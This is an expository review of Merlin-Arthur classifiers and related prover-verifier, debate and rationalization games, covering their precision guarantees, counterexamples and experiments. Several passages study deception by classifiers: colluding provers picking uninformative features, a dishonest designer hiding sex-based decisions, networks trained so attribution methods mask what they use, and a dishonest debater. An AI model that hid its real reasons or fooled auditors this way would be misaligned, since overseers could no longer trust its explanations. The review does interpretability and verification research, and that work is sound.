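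For small tables, Morgana can try every feature. Wäldchen and colleagues count 3,432 features for a record with 14 entries, but this includes only features with exactly seven entries. There are 9,908 features with up to seven entries, including the empty one. Checking all of these for 10,000 records takes about 99 million evaluations of Arthur, which is feasible for a small network. With 50 columns and ten entries shown, there are about ten billion features per record, so exhaustive search is no longer practical. Even when exhaustive search is practical, it establishes only the relative success rate, and the features can still be asymmetrically correlated.

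### The quantitative theorem

Let $B$ be the class imbalance, the probability of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal D}(M)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\epsilon_s\,\kappa/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s\,\kappa/(\alpha B)}.$$

All three players can be imperfect. The left-hand side is the average over the whole dataset. The proof for equally common classes goes as follows.

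1. Collect all the features that Merlin shows in class $l$ and Arthur accepts. They cover at least a share $1-\epsilon_c$ of class $l$, because Arthur answers correctly that often.
2. If a data point of the other class contains one of these features, a perfect Morgana can fool Arthur with it. The features therefore cover at most a share $\epsilon_s$ of the other class. For an imperfect Morgana, the ratio between the two shares is at most $\epsilon_s/(\alpha(1-\epsilon_c))$.
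3. By the definition of $\kappa$, the average ratio for single features is at most $\kappa$ times the ratio for the whole set.
4. If a feature has ratio $r$, a share $r/(1+r)$ of the data points that contain it belong to the wrong class. The graph of this function bends downwards, so its average is at most its value at the average ratio. This gives the fraction in the theorem. The remaining $\epsilon_c$ covers the cases where Merlin fails to convince Arthur, about whose features nothing is known.

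For the fish, the set covers 6/7 of its own class and 1/7 of the other, a ratio of 1/6. Multiplying by $\kappa=6$ gives 1, so half of the data points containing a given fish may belong to the wrong class. Subtracting the completeness error of 1/7 as well gives a lower bound of 5/14, or 0.36, on the average precision. The true value is 0.5, so the bound is too low by exactly the completeness error. With 99 kinds of fish and fruit, the bound is 0.49, so the theorem can't be improved by much in general.

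The theorem depends on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ only through $\kappa/\alpha$, so halving Morgana's relative success rate has the same effect as doubling the correlation. The table shows the guarantee for a completeness error of 0.05, a soundness error of 0.02 and equally common classes.

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Average precision at least | Information about the class at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
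| 2 | 0.91 | 0.56 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 39 | 0.50 | none |

With the same measured errors, Merlin's features could therefore be very informative or completely useless, depending on $\kappa/\alpha$, which isn't among the measurements. A lower soundness error can make up for a larger $\kappa/\alpha$. For example, an error of 0.002 with $\kappa/\alpha=10$ gives the same guarantee as 0.02 with $\kappa/\alpha=1$.

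The theorem is for two classes. Turan and colleagues extend it by comparing each class with all the others combined, but the guarantee is much weaker when there are many classes. With 100 equally common classes, each comparison is between 1 per cent of the data and the other 99 per cent. A Merlin who shows nothing then has an average precision of 0.98. A guarantee of 0.93 is below that, and the corresponding bound on the information is negative. Even with $\kappa/\alpha=1$, the two errors must total less than about 1 per cent before the extension guarantees any information.

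### Finite and biased test data

The user knows the two errors only from a sample, so one has to add the sampling term given earlier to each. The theorem multiplies the term for soundness by $\kappa/\alpha$. For measured errors of 0.05 and 0.02, the guaranteed average precision at 95 per cent confidence becomes:

| Test cases per class | $\kappa/\alpha=1$ | $\kappa/\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
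| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Some of this loss is avoidable, because Wäldchen and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin however rare the errors are. If Morgana never succeeds in 10,000 cases per class, the inequality still allows a soundness error of 0.015. An exact binomial calculation allows only about 0.0004 at the same confidence. Their printed lemma also divides the failures in one class by the size of the whole test set, which would halve the calculated error rates in balanced data. The denominator should be the number of test cases in that class.

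A larger sample doesn't help if the test data is unrepresentative. For this case Wäldchen and colleagues define the bias of a feature $z$ as the difference between its precision in the test distribution $\mathcal D$ and in the true distribution $\mathcal T$:

$$d_z(\mathcal D,\mathcal T)=\bigl|\,\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal D}[c(x)=l\mid z\subseteq x]-\mathbb P_{x\sim\mathcal T}[c(x)=l\mid z\subseteq x]\,\bigr| .$$

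Suppose that 95 per cent of the test photographs with water show a boat, but only 30 per cent of all photographs with water do. The bias of water is the gap between the two rates, 0.65. A feature's true precision is at least its test precision minus its bias. Wäldchen and colleagues combine this bound with the theorem and Markov's inequality. If the theorem guarantees an average precision of $1-\rho$, then with probability at least $1-\rho/\delta$ a random test case gets a feature $z$ with a true precision of at least $1-\delta-d_z$, where $d_z$ is the feature's bias.

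They conclude that every feature Merlin shows is either informative or misrepresented in the dataset. A user who sees water given as the reason for "boat" could then conclude that the data is biased. However, the lemma holds only with a certain probability. In the best row of the first table, $\rho$ is 0.07, so with $\delta=0.2$ the lemma covers 65 per cent of cases. An odd feature could also be one of the remaining 35 per cent, and uninformative in the test data as well. The conclusion is safer for features that Merlin shows again and again. (The printed lemma multiplies by $\alpha$ where the theorem divides by it, which would reward the user for choosing a weak Morgana.)

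### How large is the constant in real data?

Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ and $1/\alpha$ are of order 1, but write that they can't currently confirm that a dataset has a small $\kappa$. Turan and colleagues later state that the two quantities "cannot in general be estimated from data". They don't try to estimate them, and they call the theory a "theoretical lens" for their classifier rather than a certification for each dataset. This is the right reading of the theorem, given how much the guarantee changes between a constant of 1 and a constant of 39.

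The only general limit on $\kappa$ is the number of features per data point. If Merlin has to choose a rectangular patch of fixed size, an image has about as many patches as pixels, so $\kappa$ is at most about 784 for a handwritten digit. With $\kappa=784$, the guarantee in the top row of the table requires that Arthur be fooled no more than about once in 39,000 cases. Showing this would take almost 120,000 test cases per class without a failure. For text, *Interactive Classification 3* gives a limit of $d^2$ for a sentence of $d$ words if every run of consecutive words counts as a feature.

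If Merlin may choose any set of pixels, the limit on $\kappa$ is exponential in the size of the image, and some datasets come close to it. Suppose one class contains an all-red image and the other contains every image with exactly $m$ red pixels. Merlin shows the $m$ red pixels. Each of these features occurs once in its own class and once in the red image, like the fish. For 4 by 4 images and $m=8$, $\kappa$ is already 12,870.

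Turan and colleagues suggest that choosing at most $m$ concepts per image limits $\kappa$ to $m$. This seems wrong unless each feature is a single concept. In their protocol, Merlin's feature is the whole selection, and there are 120 ways to select three concepts out of ten.

*Interactive Classification 3* predicts that $\kappa$ is small in real datasets, much smaller than exponential. This may well be true, since nobody has reported a natural dataset that resembles the fish and fruit example, but it is only an expectation. Wäldchen and colleagues and the blog post give three reasons why a large $\kappa$ might not matter.

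### Leaving out the awkward cases

The min-max theorem doesn't contain $\kappa$ because it leaves out the data points on which Arthur fails. In the fish and fruit dataset, these are two of the 14 pictures. But these two pictures are why a single fish is uninformative. A user who receives a fish as the explanation for a new picture and doesn't know whether the rest is crowded should still give even odds.

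### Is a large constant hard to exploit?

Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, considers a Merlin and an Arthur who collude. They want the lowest possible average precision while keeping completeness and soundness above given levels. He considers one class at a time, assumes a perfect Morgana and represents the dataset as a graph that connects each feature to the data points containing it. He proves that no efficient algorithm solves this problem for every dataset, unless P = NP. (P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.)

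The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. Given a network of people, find the $k$ people with the most friendships among them. Wäldchen turns any such network into a dataset:

- Each person becomes a data point outside the class.
- Each friendship becomes two data points inside the class and two features. The honest feature occurs only in these two data points, so its precision is 1. The deceptive feature also occurs in the data points of the two friends, so its precision is 0.5.
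- The required completeness is so high that Arthur has to accept every feature Merlin shows. The required soundness lets Morgana fool him on at most $k$ data points outside the class.

Merlin can therefore use deceptive features only for friendships within a group of $k$ people. To deceive as often as possible, he has to find the group with the most friendships.

Wäldchen also shows that it is hard to come close to the worst case. If the Dense-vs-Random conjecture holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a shortfall in precision within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$ of the largest possible one, where $m$ is the number of features. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find unusually dense parts of random networks. The exponent is $1/8$ because the known factor for a network of $n$ people is about $n^{1/4}$, and such a network gives fewer than $n^2$ features. In a variant where the colluders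 fix a low precision and try to look as sound as possible to an auditor, the factor is about $m^{1/4}$, under a stronger conjecture.

These results offer weaker protection than they appear to, because they concern the worst case and so allow an algorithm to succeed on most datasets. Wäldchen points out that training a classifier is also hard in the worst case, yet people do it every day. He hopes for a proof that deception is hard on average, and thinks the conjecture could help because it is about random networks. But such a proof would need a realistic description of how features and data points are connected in datasets, which nobody has.

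The factor is also small. With 99 kinds of fish and 99 kinds of fruit there are 198 features, and the eighth root of 198 is about 1.9. Dividing the shortfall of 0.5 by 1.9 leaves 0.26, whereas the precision of the full set of fish falls short by only 0.01. Wäldchen acknowledges this gap, which can be of order $m$, but still concludes that Merlin's features will be "far from uninformative". That conclusion doesn't follow from a worst-case result.

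Uninformative features can also arise without collusion. In Wäldchen's construction, an honest feature is always available, and the colluders have to search for places to use a deceptive one. In the fish and fruit dataset, however, no single fish or fruit has a precision above 0.5. Ordinary training would arrive at the strategy without a difficult search, because that strategy gives Arthur the best scores.

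According to *Interactive Classification 3*, determining $\kappa$ is as hard as exploiting it. So if $\kappa$ is too hard for a dishonest Merlin to exploit, it is also too hard for a user to determine when checking the dataset.

### Do uninformative features carry over to new data?

Merlin and Arthur learn on training data, but the user measures completeness and soundness on test data. A strategy that works on the training images by using an intricate set of pixels will probably fail on new ones. Wäldchen and colleagues see this as a second barrier to exploiting a large $\kappa$. *Interactive Classification 3* calls the analysis "highly speculative" and notes that nobody has verified it on real data.

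The argument is plausible for the red pixels, where Arthur would have to remember thousands of arbitrary patterns if the rule weren't so simple. It doesn't work for the fish, because a network that has learned to recognise fish can use the same strategy on new pictures. More broadly, the need to generalise excludes arbitrary sets of features, but not natural categories.

For natural categories, a better remedy is to define the feature as broadly as Arthur does. If Merlin's message is just "a fish" or "a fruit", without specifying which one, each picture contains one feature and $\kappa$ is 1. With Merlin's behaviour and both errors unchanged, the theorem then guarantees an average precision of 5/7, or 0.71, and the true value is 0.76. For image patches, someone would first have to find out which patches Arthur treats as the same, but his parameters are as hard to interpret as those of any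 other network.

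## Would a different protocol do as well?

The Merlin-Arthur guarantee depends on Arthur judging each feature on its own, without knowing which selector sent it. Other games have different rules. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate pair of selectors for each class. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover that always argues for the same answer. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a judge sees the evidence of two opposing sides before deciding. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) adds a second classifier that predicts the class from whatever the selector left out.

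| Game | What the verifier sees | The opponent wins if | What the researchers prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wäldchen and colleagues | One feature from an unknown sender | Arthur names the wrong class | A lower bound on average precision |
| Chang and colleagues | Selected words from an unknown sender | The verifier attributes its words to the cooperative selector | The best selectors pick words typical of the class, if words are independent |
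| Anil and colleagues | A message and some or all of the input | The verifier wrongly answers "yes" | With the right order of moves, equilibria are complete and sound, if a perfect strategy exists |
| Irving and colleagues | Everything both sides reveal | The judge sides with the dishonest debater | Debate can settle harder questions than a single proof can |
| Yu and colleagues | The selected words | The second classifier names the class from the rest | A selection that meets three conditions is optimal |

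### Separate selectors or a single prover

Chang and colleagues work with text, such as positive and negative reviews. For the positive class, a cooperative selector picks words from positive reviews and an adversarial one picks words from negative reviews. The verifier estimates the probability that the words came from the cooperative selector, and both selectors are trained to raise that estimate. Another two selectors and a verifier do the same for the negative class.

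Suppose commas occur in 90 per cent of all reviews, while "superb" occurs in 30 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones. If the cooperative selector shows a comma whenever it can, the adversary does the same, and the verifier can only guess. If the cooperative selector shows "superb" instead, the adversary can do so in only 5 per cent of negative reviews. When the classes are equally common, the verifier's best estimate of the probability that a review showing "superb" is positive is 30/35, or about 0.86, which is the word's precision.

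The theorem of Chang and colleagues covers the case where words occur independently of each other within each class and the selectors choose each word without regard to the rest. If the cooperative selector shows word $i$ in a share $p_i$ of positive reviews, and the word occurs in a share $Q_i$ of negative ones, the best adversary shows it in a share

$$\min\{p_i,\,Q_i\}$$

of negative reviews. Under some further assumptions, the best cooperative selector shows only words that are more common in its own class. Among these it picks the set that is most informative by a measure that generalises mutual information.

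Wäldchen and colleagues point out that if words were independent, one could model the data distribution directly. For text, this would only require counting how often each word occurs in each class, so Chang and colleagues' theorem covers the case where the game is least necessary. The theorem also requires perfect players and doesn't limit how uninformative the words can be when the players are good but not perfect. Chang and colleagues let the selectors consider context in their experiments, which the theorem doesn't cover.

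Chang and colleagues compared the selected words with passages that people had marked as relevant. On Amazon book reviews, 69 per cent of the selected words lay in such passages, against 55 per cent for the older method of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, which has no adversary. On beer reviews, the share was higher than the older method's for appearance (76 against 72 per cent) and palate (57 against 53 per cent), but lower for aroma (50 against 71 per cent). They suggest that the marked passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism. These figures measure agreement with people's judgement, not how well the words predict the class.

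In another test, people saw only the words the adversary had selected from a beer review and had to guess the reviewer's opinion. They guessed wrong 59 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the aspect. Chang and colleagues count this as a success because they want their method to find the arguments for both sides. In the Merlin-Arthur protocol it would count as poor soundness, although these readers couldn't answer "Don't know" and would have been wrong half the time by chance. A favourable review can contain a real criticism, and a verifier that accepts such phrases as evidence of a negative review can't be perfectly sound.

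Anil and colleagues combine the two selectors into one prover that always argues for "yes", so it helps the verifier when the true answer is "yes" and misleads it when the true answer is "no". Wäldchen and colleagues describe this prover as arguing for a random class. They object that, with ten classes, it would support the right one only a tenth of the time. But in the games that Anil and colleagues analyse, the prover always argues for the same answer, so a user with ten classes could run one game for each.

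The order in which the players commit to a strategy matters. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and the prover commits first. If it sends a valid proof whenever one exists, the verifier learns to recognise every "no", and under logarithmic scoring the prover's loss is infinite when the verifier is certain of "no". The prover does best by sending the same message for every input, which reveals nothing, so the verifier stays at even odds and the prover loses only 1 bit.

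If the verifier commits first, before either player knows the input, it can choose to accept only valid proofs, and the prover can do no better than supply them. Anil and colleagues prove that the equilibria of this version are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If both players commit at once, those protocols are still equilibria, but there are also equilibria in which the verifier ignores every message.

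All of this assumes that a perfect strategy exists. If the messages are features and the verifier sees nothing else, then under a perfect strategy no feature the verifier accepts for "yes" ever occurs in a "no" input. Each of these features therefore has a precision of 1, which asymmetric feature correlation can't lower. But no such strategy exists for the fish and fruit pictures if the selector may show only one item, and the equilibrium theorems don't cover nearly perfect strategies.

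Anil and colleagues tested the game on images of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing one small plus sign in red or blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover, which always argued for blue, could tell it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways, by training the prover further and by optimising the message for each image directly. The verifier still recognised every blue plus and rejected at least 99 per cent of the images without one. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover rejected none of them. (The results table calls these rejection rates "precision", but a verifier that recognises every blue plus can't have a precision of zero. The caption's word, "specificity", fits.)

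These results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four training runs, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. The experiment shows that training can succeed, but not how often. Attacks on a frozen verifier would also be useful for Merlin-Arthur classifiers, because a Morgana trained alongside Arthur may miss weaknesses that a new Morgana would find.

### Showing the verifier both sides

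Irving and colleagues tested debate on handwritten digits. They first trained a judge to name the digit from six non-black pixels chosen at random. Two debaters then took turns revealing pixels until they had revealed six in total. The honest debater tried to get the judge to name the right digit, and the other tried to get it to name a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9 per cent of the time, whereas the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when given random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 per cent.

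The increase is impressive because half of the pixels came from a debater trying to mislead the judge. But OpenAI reports the 88.9 per cent for games in which both debaters had to declare their digits in advance. This may explain part of the increase, since a random guess is right half the time with two digits to choose from and only a tenth of the time with ten. An honest selector working alone might also do better than random pixels, but debate has the advantage that the user doesn't have to know which side is honest.

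The judge had learned from random pixels before the debaters started, so it couldn't agree on a code with either of them. Wäldchen and colleagues show what can happen with a judge that is free to use any strategy. Their example uses pairs of consecutive numbers, but it is easier to follow on a clock face. Each data point is a pair of neighbouring hours. The pairs 1–2, 3–4 and so on up to 11–12 form class A, and the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and so on up to 12–1 form class B. A feature is a single hour. Every hour occurs in one pair of each class, so its precision is 0.5 and it carries no information. (In the printed version the numbers form a row, so the first and the last occur in only one class. Joining the ends removes this flaw.)

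Merlin always shows the earlier hour of the pair. If Morgana shows the later hour, Arthur sees the whole pair and knows the class. If she repeats Merlin's hour or shows nothing, Arthur assumes that the hour he sees is the earlier one. He is right every time, even though Merlin's features are uninformative.

In the Merlin-Arthur protocol, Morgana could break this code. For the pair 2–3, she would show only the 3, and Arthur would mistake it for the start of 3–4 and name the wrong class. This attack fails in a debate because Arthur also sees Merlin's 2.

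If Arthur has to judge one hour at a time, he fails on at least a third of the pairs. Take 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. To get the middle pair right, he must accept either 2 or 3 as evidence for class B. But 2 also occurs in 1–2 and 3 also occurs in 3–4, which both belong to class A, so Morgana can use the hour he accepts to fool him there. The same holds for any three neighbouring pairs. With the best strategy, the completeness and soundness errors are both 1/3. The asymmetric feature correlation is 2, so with a perfect Morgana and equally common classes the lower bound on average precision is

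$$1-\frac13-\frac{2\cdot\frac13}{1-\frac13+2\cdot\frac13}=\frac16 .$$

The true value is 0.5. The bound is correct but far too low, and the user can tell from the high error rates that something is wrong, whereas the debate has no errors.

The example rules out a general theorem that a judge's success in debate implies informative features. Such a theorem would need to restrict the data or the judge's strategies. A judge trained on random selections would give even odds on seeing a single hour, so the example isn't evidence that the digit experiment went wrong. Fixing the judge in advance therefore prevents this code, though the three-coin example showed that a predictor trained on random masks can still reward other encodings.

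Debate is open to this problem for the same reason that it is good at finding right answers. Irving and colleagues compare it with checking a single proof, which lets a judge with limited time settle questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With optimal play on both sides, debate lets the judge settle every question in PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. The judge can do this by also learning from what the other side couldn't refute. On the clock face, a 3 indicates class A only because neither side produced a 2. Their failure to produce one is a good reason to believe the answer, but it isn't a feature of the input.

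### Checking what was left out

Yu and colleagues look for encoding in the part of the input that the selector doesn't show. If the selector shows the sea to signal "boat", the hull remains in the rest of the picture, and a second classifier can recognise the boat from it. The selector's loss, apart from penalties on the length and number of selected passages, is

$$L_p+\lambda\,\max\{L_p-L_c+h,\;0\},$$

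where $L_p$ is the loss of the predictor that sees the selected part, $L_c$ is the loss of the classifier that sees the rest, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The second term disappears once the rest is less useful than the selected part by a margin of at least $h$.

They prove that a selection is optimal if it meets three conditions. The selected part must predict the class as well as the whole input does, the rest must predict it worse by the required margin, and the selected part must be short and consist of few passages. As with the prover-verifier games, the theorem doesn't help if no selection meets the conditions. This will often happen with images, because hiding 50 pixels of a handwritten 8 usually leaves a recognisable 8. The method is better suited to short texts with one decisive phrase.

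The selector in Yu and colleagues' game also has a different task from Merlin's. In the example of a coin and its exact copy, Merlin can show either entry, because one is enough for Arthur. The selector has to show both, because the second classifier could read the result from whichever entry was left out. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore expect the selector's choices to contain Merlin's. The larger selection would be more useful to an auditor who wants to find every entry that reveals an applicant's sex, and the smaller one to someone who wants a brief reason for a decision.

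Asymmetric feature correlation also causes trouble here. In the 14 pictures of fish and fruit, the selector can again show a fish for one class and a fruit for the other. The predictor is right on the 12 pictures with a single item. The second classifier receives an empty picture for each of those 12 and has to guess, so it can identify only the two crowded ones. Its expected accuracy is 8/14, or 57 per cent, and drops to 50.5 per cent with 99 kinds of fish and 99 kinds of fruit. Both scores look good, although each fish and each fruit is uninformative.

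A second counterexample from Wäldchen and colleagues produces perfect scores. It consists of four film reviews in which one word reverses the meaning of another, and the selector uses the word "The" as a secret sign for the reversal. These four reviews have the same structure:

| Review | Class | Selected | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | positive | good | The film is |
| The film isn't good | negative | The … good | film isn't |
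| The film is bad | negative | bad | The film is |
| The film isn't bad | positive | The … bad | film isn't |

The four selections are all different, so the predictor can learn the class of each and is always right. Each remainder occurs once in each class, so the second classifier does no better than chance. But "good" occurs in one positive and one negative review, and so does "bad". Adding "The" to either word gives no further information about the class, because every review contains it. The selected words therefore carry no information about the class, and the predictor relies entirely on whether the selector included "The".

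Morgana would break this code by showing "good" without "The" in the second review. To convince Arthur safely, Merlin would have to show "good" together with "is" or "isn't", a pair that determines the class.

The reviews show that even a bound that accounts for asymmetric feature correlation would need further conditions to turn the two classifiers' accuracies into a guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues don't claim that such codes are likely in practice. They note that the selected words overlap with informative ones, and that a more careful objective for the selector might solve the problem. This code is less misleading than the sea-and-sky code, since a reader who sees "good" gets half of the real evidence.

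None of these games, including the Merlin-Arthur protocol, removes misleading correlations in the data itself. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), by the four researchers behind both text games, acknowledges that the earlier methods can't separate words with a stable relation to the class from words that are merely correlated with it.

### Proofs that don't consist of features

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) study how a trusted verifier with limited computing power can learn to solve a task with help from one or more powerful provers that it can't trust. Their framework generalises the games of Anil and colleagues and covers several earlier protocols, and they add new ones. Their experiments cover a simple version of graph isomorphism (deciding whether two networks have the same structure) and a task in which large language models check computer code.

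Such protocols are designed to produce a correct answer, which doesn't require an informative feature. In a textbook example, a prover tries to convince a verifier that two networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its node labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures are different, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the verifier has excellent reason to believe that the networks are different, but it doesn't know which part of them makes the difference.

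## How have Merlin-Arthur classifiers performed in experiments?

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the protocol on two small datasets. They used census records to examine whether a dishonest designer can hide the reason for a decision, and handwritten digits to compare the lower bound on average precision with the precision they measured by counting. Later work applied the protocol to human-readable concepts instead of pixels, and to documents that a language model uses to answer questions.

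### Hiding the reason for a decision

Wäldchen and colleagues used the census data to simulate an employer who hires only men and wants to conceal it. Arthur had to predict each person's sex, and sex was also one of the columns that Merlin could show. The researchers removed marital status and relationship, which both indicate a person's sex, and a third column with no useful content, leaving eleven columns. They trained on 19,564 records and tested on 9,826, with equal numbers of men and women. Merlin could show only one column per person and was penalised for showing sex.

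| Weight on Morgana | Penalty for showing sex | What Merlin showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | High completeness |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | High completeness, but Morgana could exploit the code |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | High completeness and soundness of at least 90% |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Completeness of 45% |
| 0.67, with all but the useless column | 10 | Mostly relationship | Completeness of 71% |

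The second row shows the same kind of code as the sea-and-sky example. The data includes education and working hours for everyone, so Morgana could show Arthur a man's working hours and he would take the man for a woman. Once training penalised such mistakes, Merlin had to either show sex or let Arthur lose much of his accuracy.

Wäldchen and colleagues describe the 45 per cent as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. The comparison with chance is misleading because Arthur can also answer "Don't know". If Merlin's column makes Arthur name the wrong sex, Morgana can show him the same column. As long as she doesn't miss any such columns, a soundness of 90 per cent means that Arthur names the wrong sex for Merlin's column in at most 10 per cent of cases. He is then right in 45 per cent of cases, wrong in at most 10 per cent and undecided in the rest. When he names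 a sex, he is right at least 82 per cent of the time, so a dishonest employer could still use his answers.

This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees informative features, not fair decisions. The last row is an example. The relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it is good evidence of a person's sex, and Merlin can show it without any code. The user sees which column Merlin relies on, but has to recognise that it is a proxy for sex.

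For each setting, Wäldchen and colleagues reported results from the training epoch with the highest completeness among those with at least 90 per cent soundness. This choice favours the dishonest designer, so the drop to 45 per cent is stronger evidence than it would be from a randomly chosen epoch.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested whether a designer could make six common attribution methods, including DeepShap and guided backpropagation, give misleading scores. An ordinary network trained to predict sex from data that included a sex column was always right, and all six methods ranked that column as the most important. Without it, the network's accuracy was 75 per cent. The researchers then restored the column and trained a new network for each method, penalising the score for sex and rewarding the scores for the other columns. These networks were about 98 per cent accurate, so they must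 have used the sex column, but sex no longer stood out in the scores.

The result shows that attribution scores can fail to reflect what a network uses. Each network had to produce misleading scores under only one of the six methods, so the result doesn't show that a single network could make all six misleading at once. An auditor who applied several methods might still notice the discrepancy.

### Comparing the bound with measured precision

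In the second experiment, Arthur had to tell a handwritten 2 from a 4, or a 6 from a 9. Merlin's features were small enough to occur in several images, so Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate precision by counting. One feature he selected for a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of which showed a 4. A single count gives only a rough estimate, since 13 matches out of 13 are compatible with a precision as low as 0.79 at 95 per cent confidence, but averaging over many images reduces the error.

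The experiments compared three pairs of selectors: two optimisers, two networks, and a hybrid with a network as Merlin and an optimiser as Morgana. The computed bound assumes that $\kappa/\alpha$, the unknown constant in the theorem, is of order 1.

With large masks, the bound was close to the measured precision. With small masks, it was far below it, partly because Arthur tended to classify one of the two classes poorly. Suppose Arthur correctly classifies 95 per cent of the 6s from Merlin's features, but only 40 per cent of the 9s. Completeness is the lower of the two rates, so the bound is at most 0.4, even if every feature has a precision of 0.95. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest changing Arthur's training to keep completeness equal across the classes.

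The bound was also too low for the hybrid. Merlin's network had to generalise from the training images to new ones, while Morgana's optimiser could search each test image directly. Morgana therefore probably had a relative success rate above 1. The theorem would give a higher bound for such a rate, but the rate is unknown. The bound was closest to the measured precision when both selectors were of the same kind.

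Over ten training runs, the bound was always below the measured precision. Wäldchen and colleagues take this as evidence that $\kappa$ and $1/\alpha$ are small, though they say this needs more extensive testing on other datasets. The test isn't very sensitive. For example, if the completeness error is 0.10 and the soundness error is 0.02, the bound with $\kappa/\alpha=1$ is 0.88. It assigns zero precision to the features that fail to convince Arthur. If their precision is 0.8, the average precision is at least 0.90 even with $\kappa/\alpha=4$. The measured precision would then be above the computed bound even though the assumed constant was four times too small.

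### Training without Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues also measured how much information Merlin passes on by his choice of feature. They used the digits 1 to 5 and a quantity they call cooperative information,

$$I_{\text{coop}}=\max\{0,\;H(\text{class}\mid\text{feature})-H_b(P_e)-P_e\log_2(C-1)\},$$

where $P_e$ is Arthur's error rate and $C$ the number of classes. The first entropy is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only that the image contains the feature. The other two terms come from Fano's inequality and limit the uncertainty that remains after Merlin's message, given how rarely Arthur is wrong. If the feature leaves 1.5 bits of uncertainty and Arthur is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the message leaves at most 0.39 bits. At least 1.1 bits must then have come from Merlin's choice.

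Without Morgana, Arthur's error rate stayed low as the masks shrank, although the features became less informative. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5 per cent, the cooperative information fell to zero even for small masks, and Arthur made more errors. These extra errors are expected when Merlin doesn't encode the class in his choice of features, because a few pixels often don't determine the digit. However, cooperative information is only a lower limit on how much Merlin encodes. Fano's inequality is less informative when Arthur is often wrong, so a value of zero for small masks doesn't exclude a weak code.

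### Training stability

Results varied little between runs with large masks, but much more with small ones. With large masks, the players can come close to a perfect strategy, which none of them would gain by changing. With small masks, they alternated between good completeness and good soundness during training. Giving Morgana more than half the weight in Arthur's loss made training more stable.

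Wäldchen and colleagues also tried training a separate network for each class to convince Arthur that any image belonged to that class. Merlin used the network for the true class, and Morgana used whichever of the others misled Arthur most. This was considerably less stable, although they had expected it to be more stable because every network would still have something to learn when Arthur was hard to fool. They suspect that a network that both helps and misleads Arthur is more sensitive to changes in his strategy.

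In the setup with two networks, Morgana's learning rate was a hundredth of Merlin's. This may have kept her from diverging, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to make her at least as strong as Merlin, so the results with optimisers are more convincing.

### Concepts instead of pixels

The digit images are tiny, and scattered pixels mean little to people. Turan and colleagues address both problems with the Neural Concept Verifier. A pretrained network, the concept extractor, stays fixed during training and turns each image into a list of concepts with numerical values. Merlin and Morgana then each choose a fixed number of concepts, and Arthur sees only those concepts and their values.

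The experiments used two extractors. For computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, the Neural Concept Binder divided each image into objects and described them with 64 entries, of which Merlin could show 12. For photographs, CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, scored how well each image matched 10,000 common words and short phrases from image captions. Merlin could show 32 of these scores.

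Many earlier concept-based classifiers, known as concept bottleneck models, predict the class by adding up weighted concept scores. Such a linear rule can't count. Turan and colleagues generated images with one to four shapes and asked whether exactly one was blue. Given perfect concepts, a linear model was 68 per cent accurate and a small neural network 98 per cent. Arthur is therefore a non-linear network, and Merlin selects only a few concepts, which is supposed to keep the decision understandable.

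The table shows accuracy in per cent. For the two Merlin-Arthur classifiers, this means completeness averaged over all test images. The classes in the two CLEVR-Hans datasets depend on combinations of shapes, and those in COCOLogic depend on logical rules about the objects in photographs. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have 100 and 1,000 ordinary classes.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Linear concept model | Non-linear concept model | Merlin-Arthur on pixels | Neural Concept Verifier |
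|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.9 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7 | 89.1 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 79.3 | 15.3 | 83.3 |
| COCOLogic | 65.8 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 42.6 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 35.1 | 67.0 |

The soundness of the Neural Concept Verifier was above 99.9 per cent on every dataset except COCOLogic, where it was 97.9 per cent. Training was also faster than with pixels, taking about five hours instead of three days on ImageNet and about 20 minutes instead of more than a day on CIFAR-100.

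The CIFAR-100 comparison puts the pixel version at a disadvantage. It could show only 32 of 1,024 pixels, too few to identify one of 100 classes reliably, while the concept version could show 32 scores that each summarise the whole image. The pixel version did well on the coloured shapes, where it could show 1,500 pixels.

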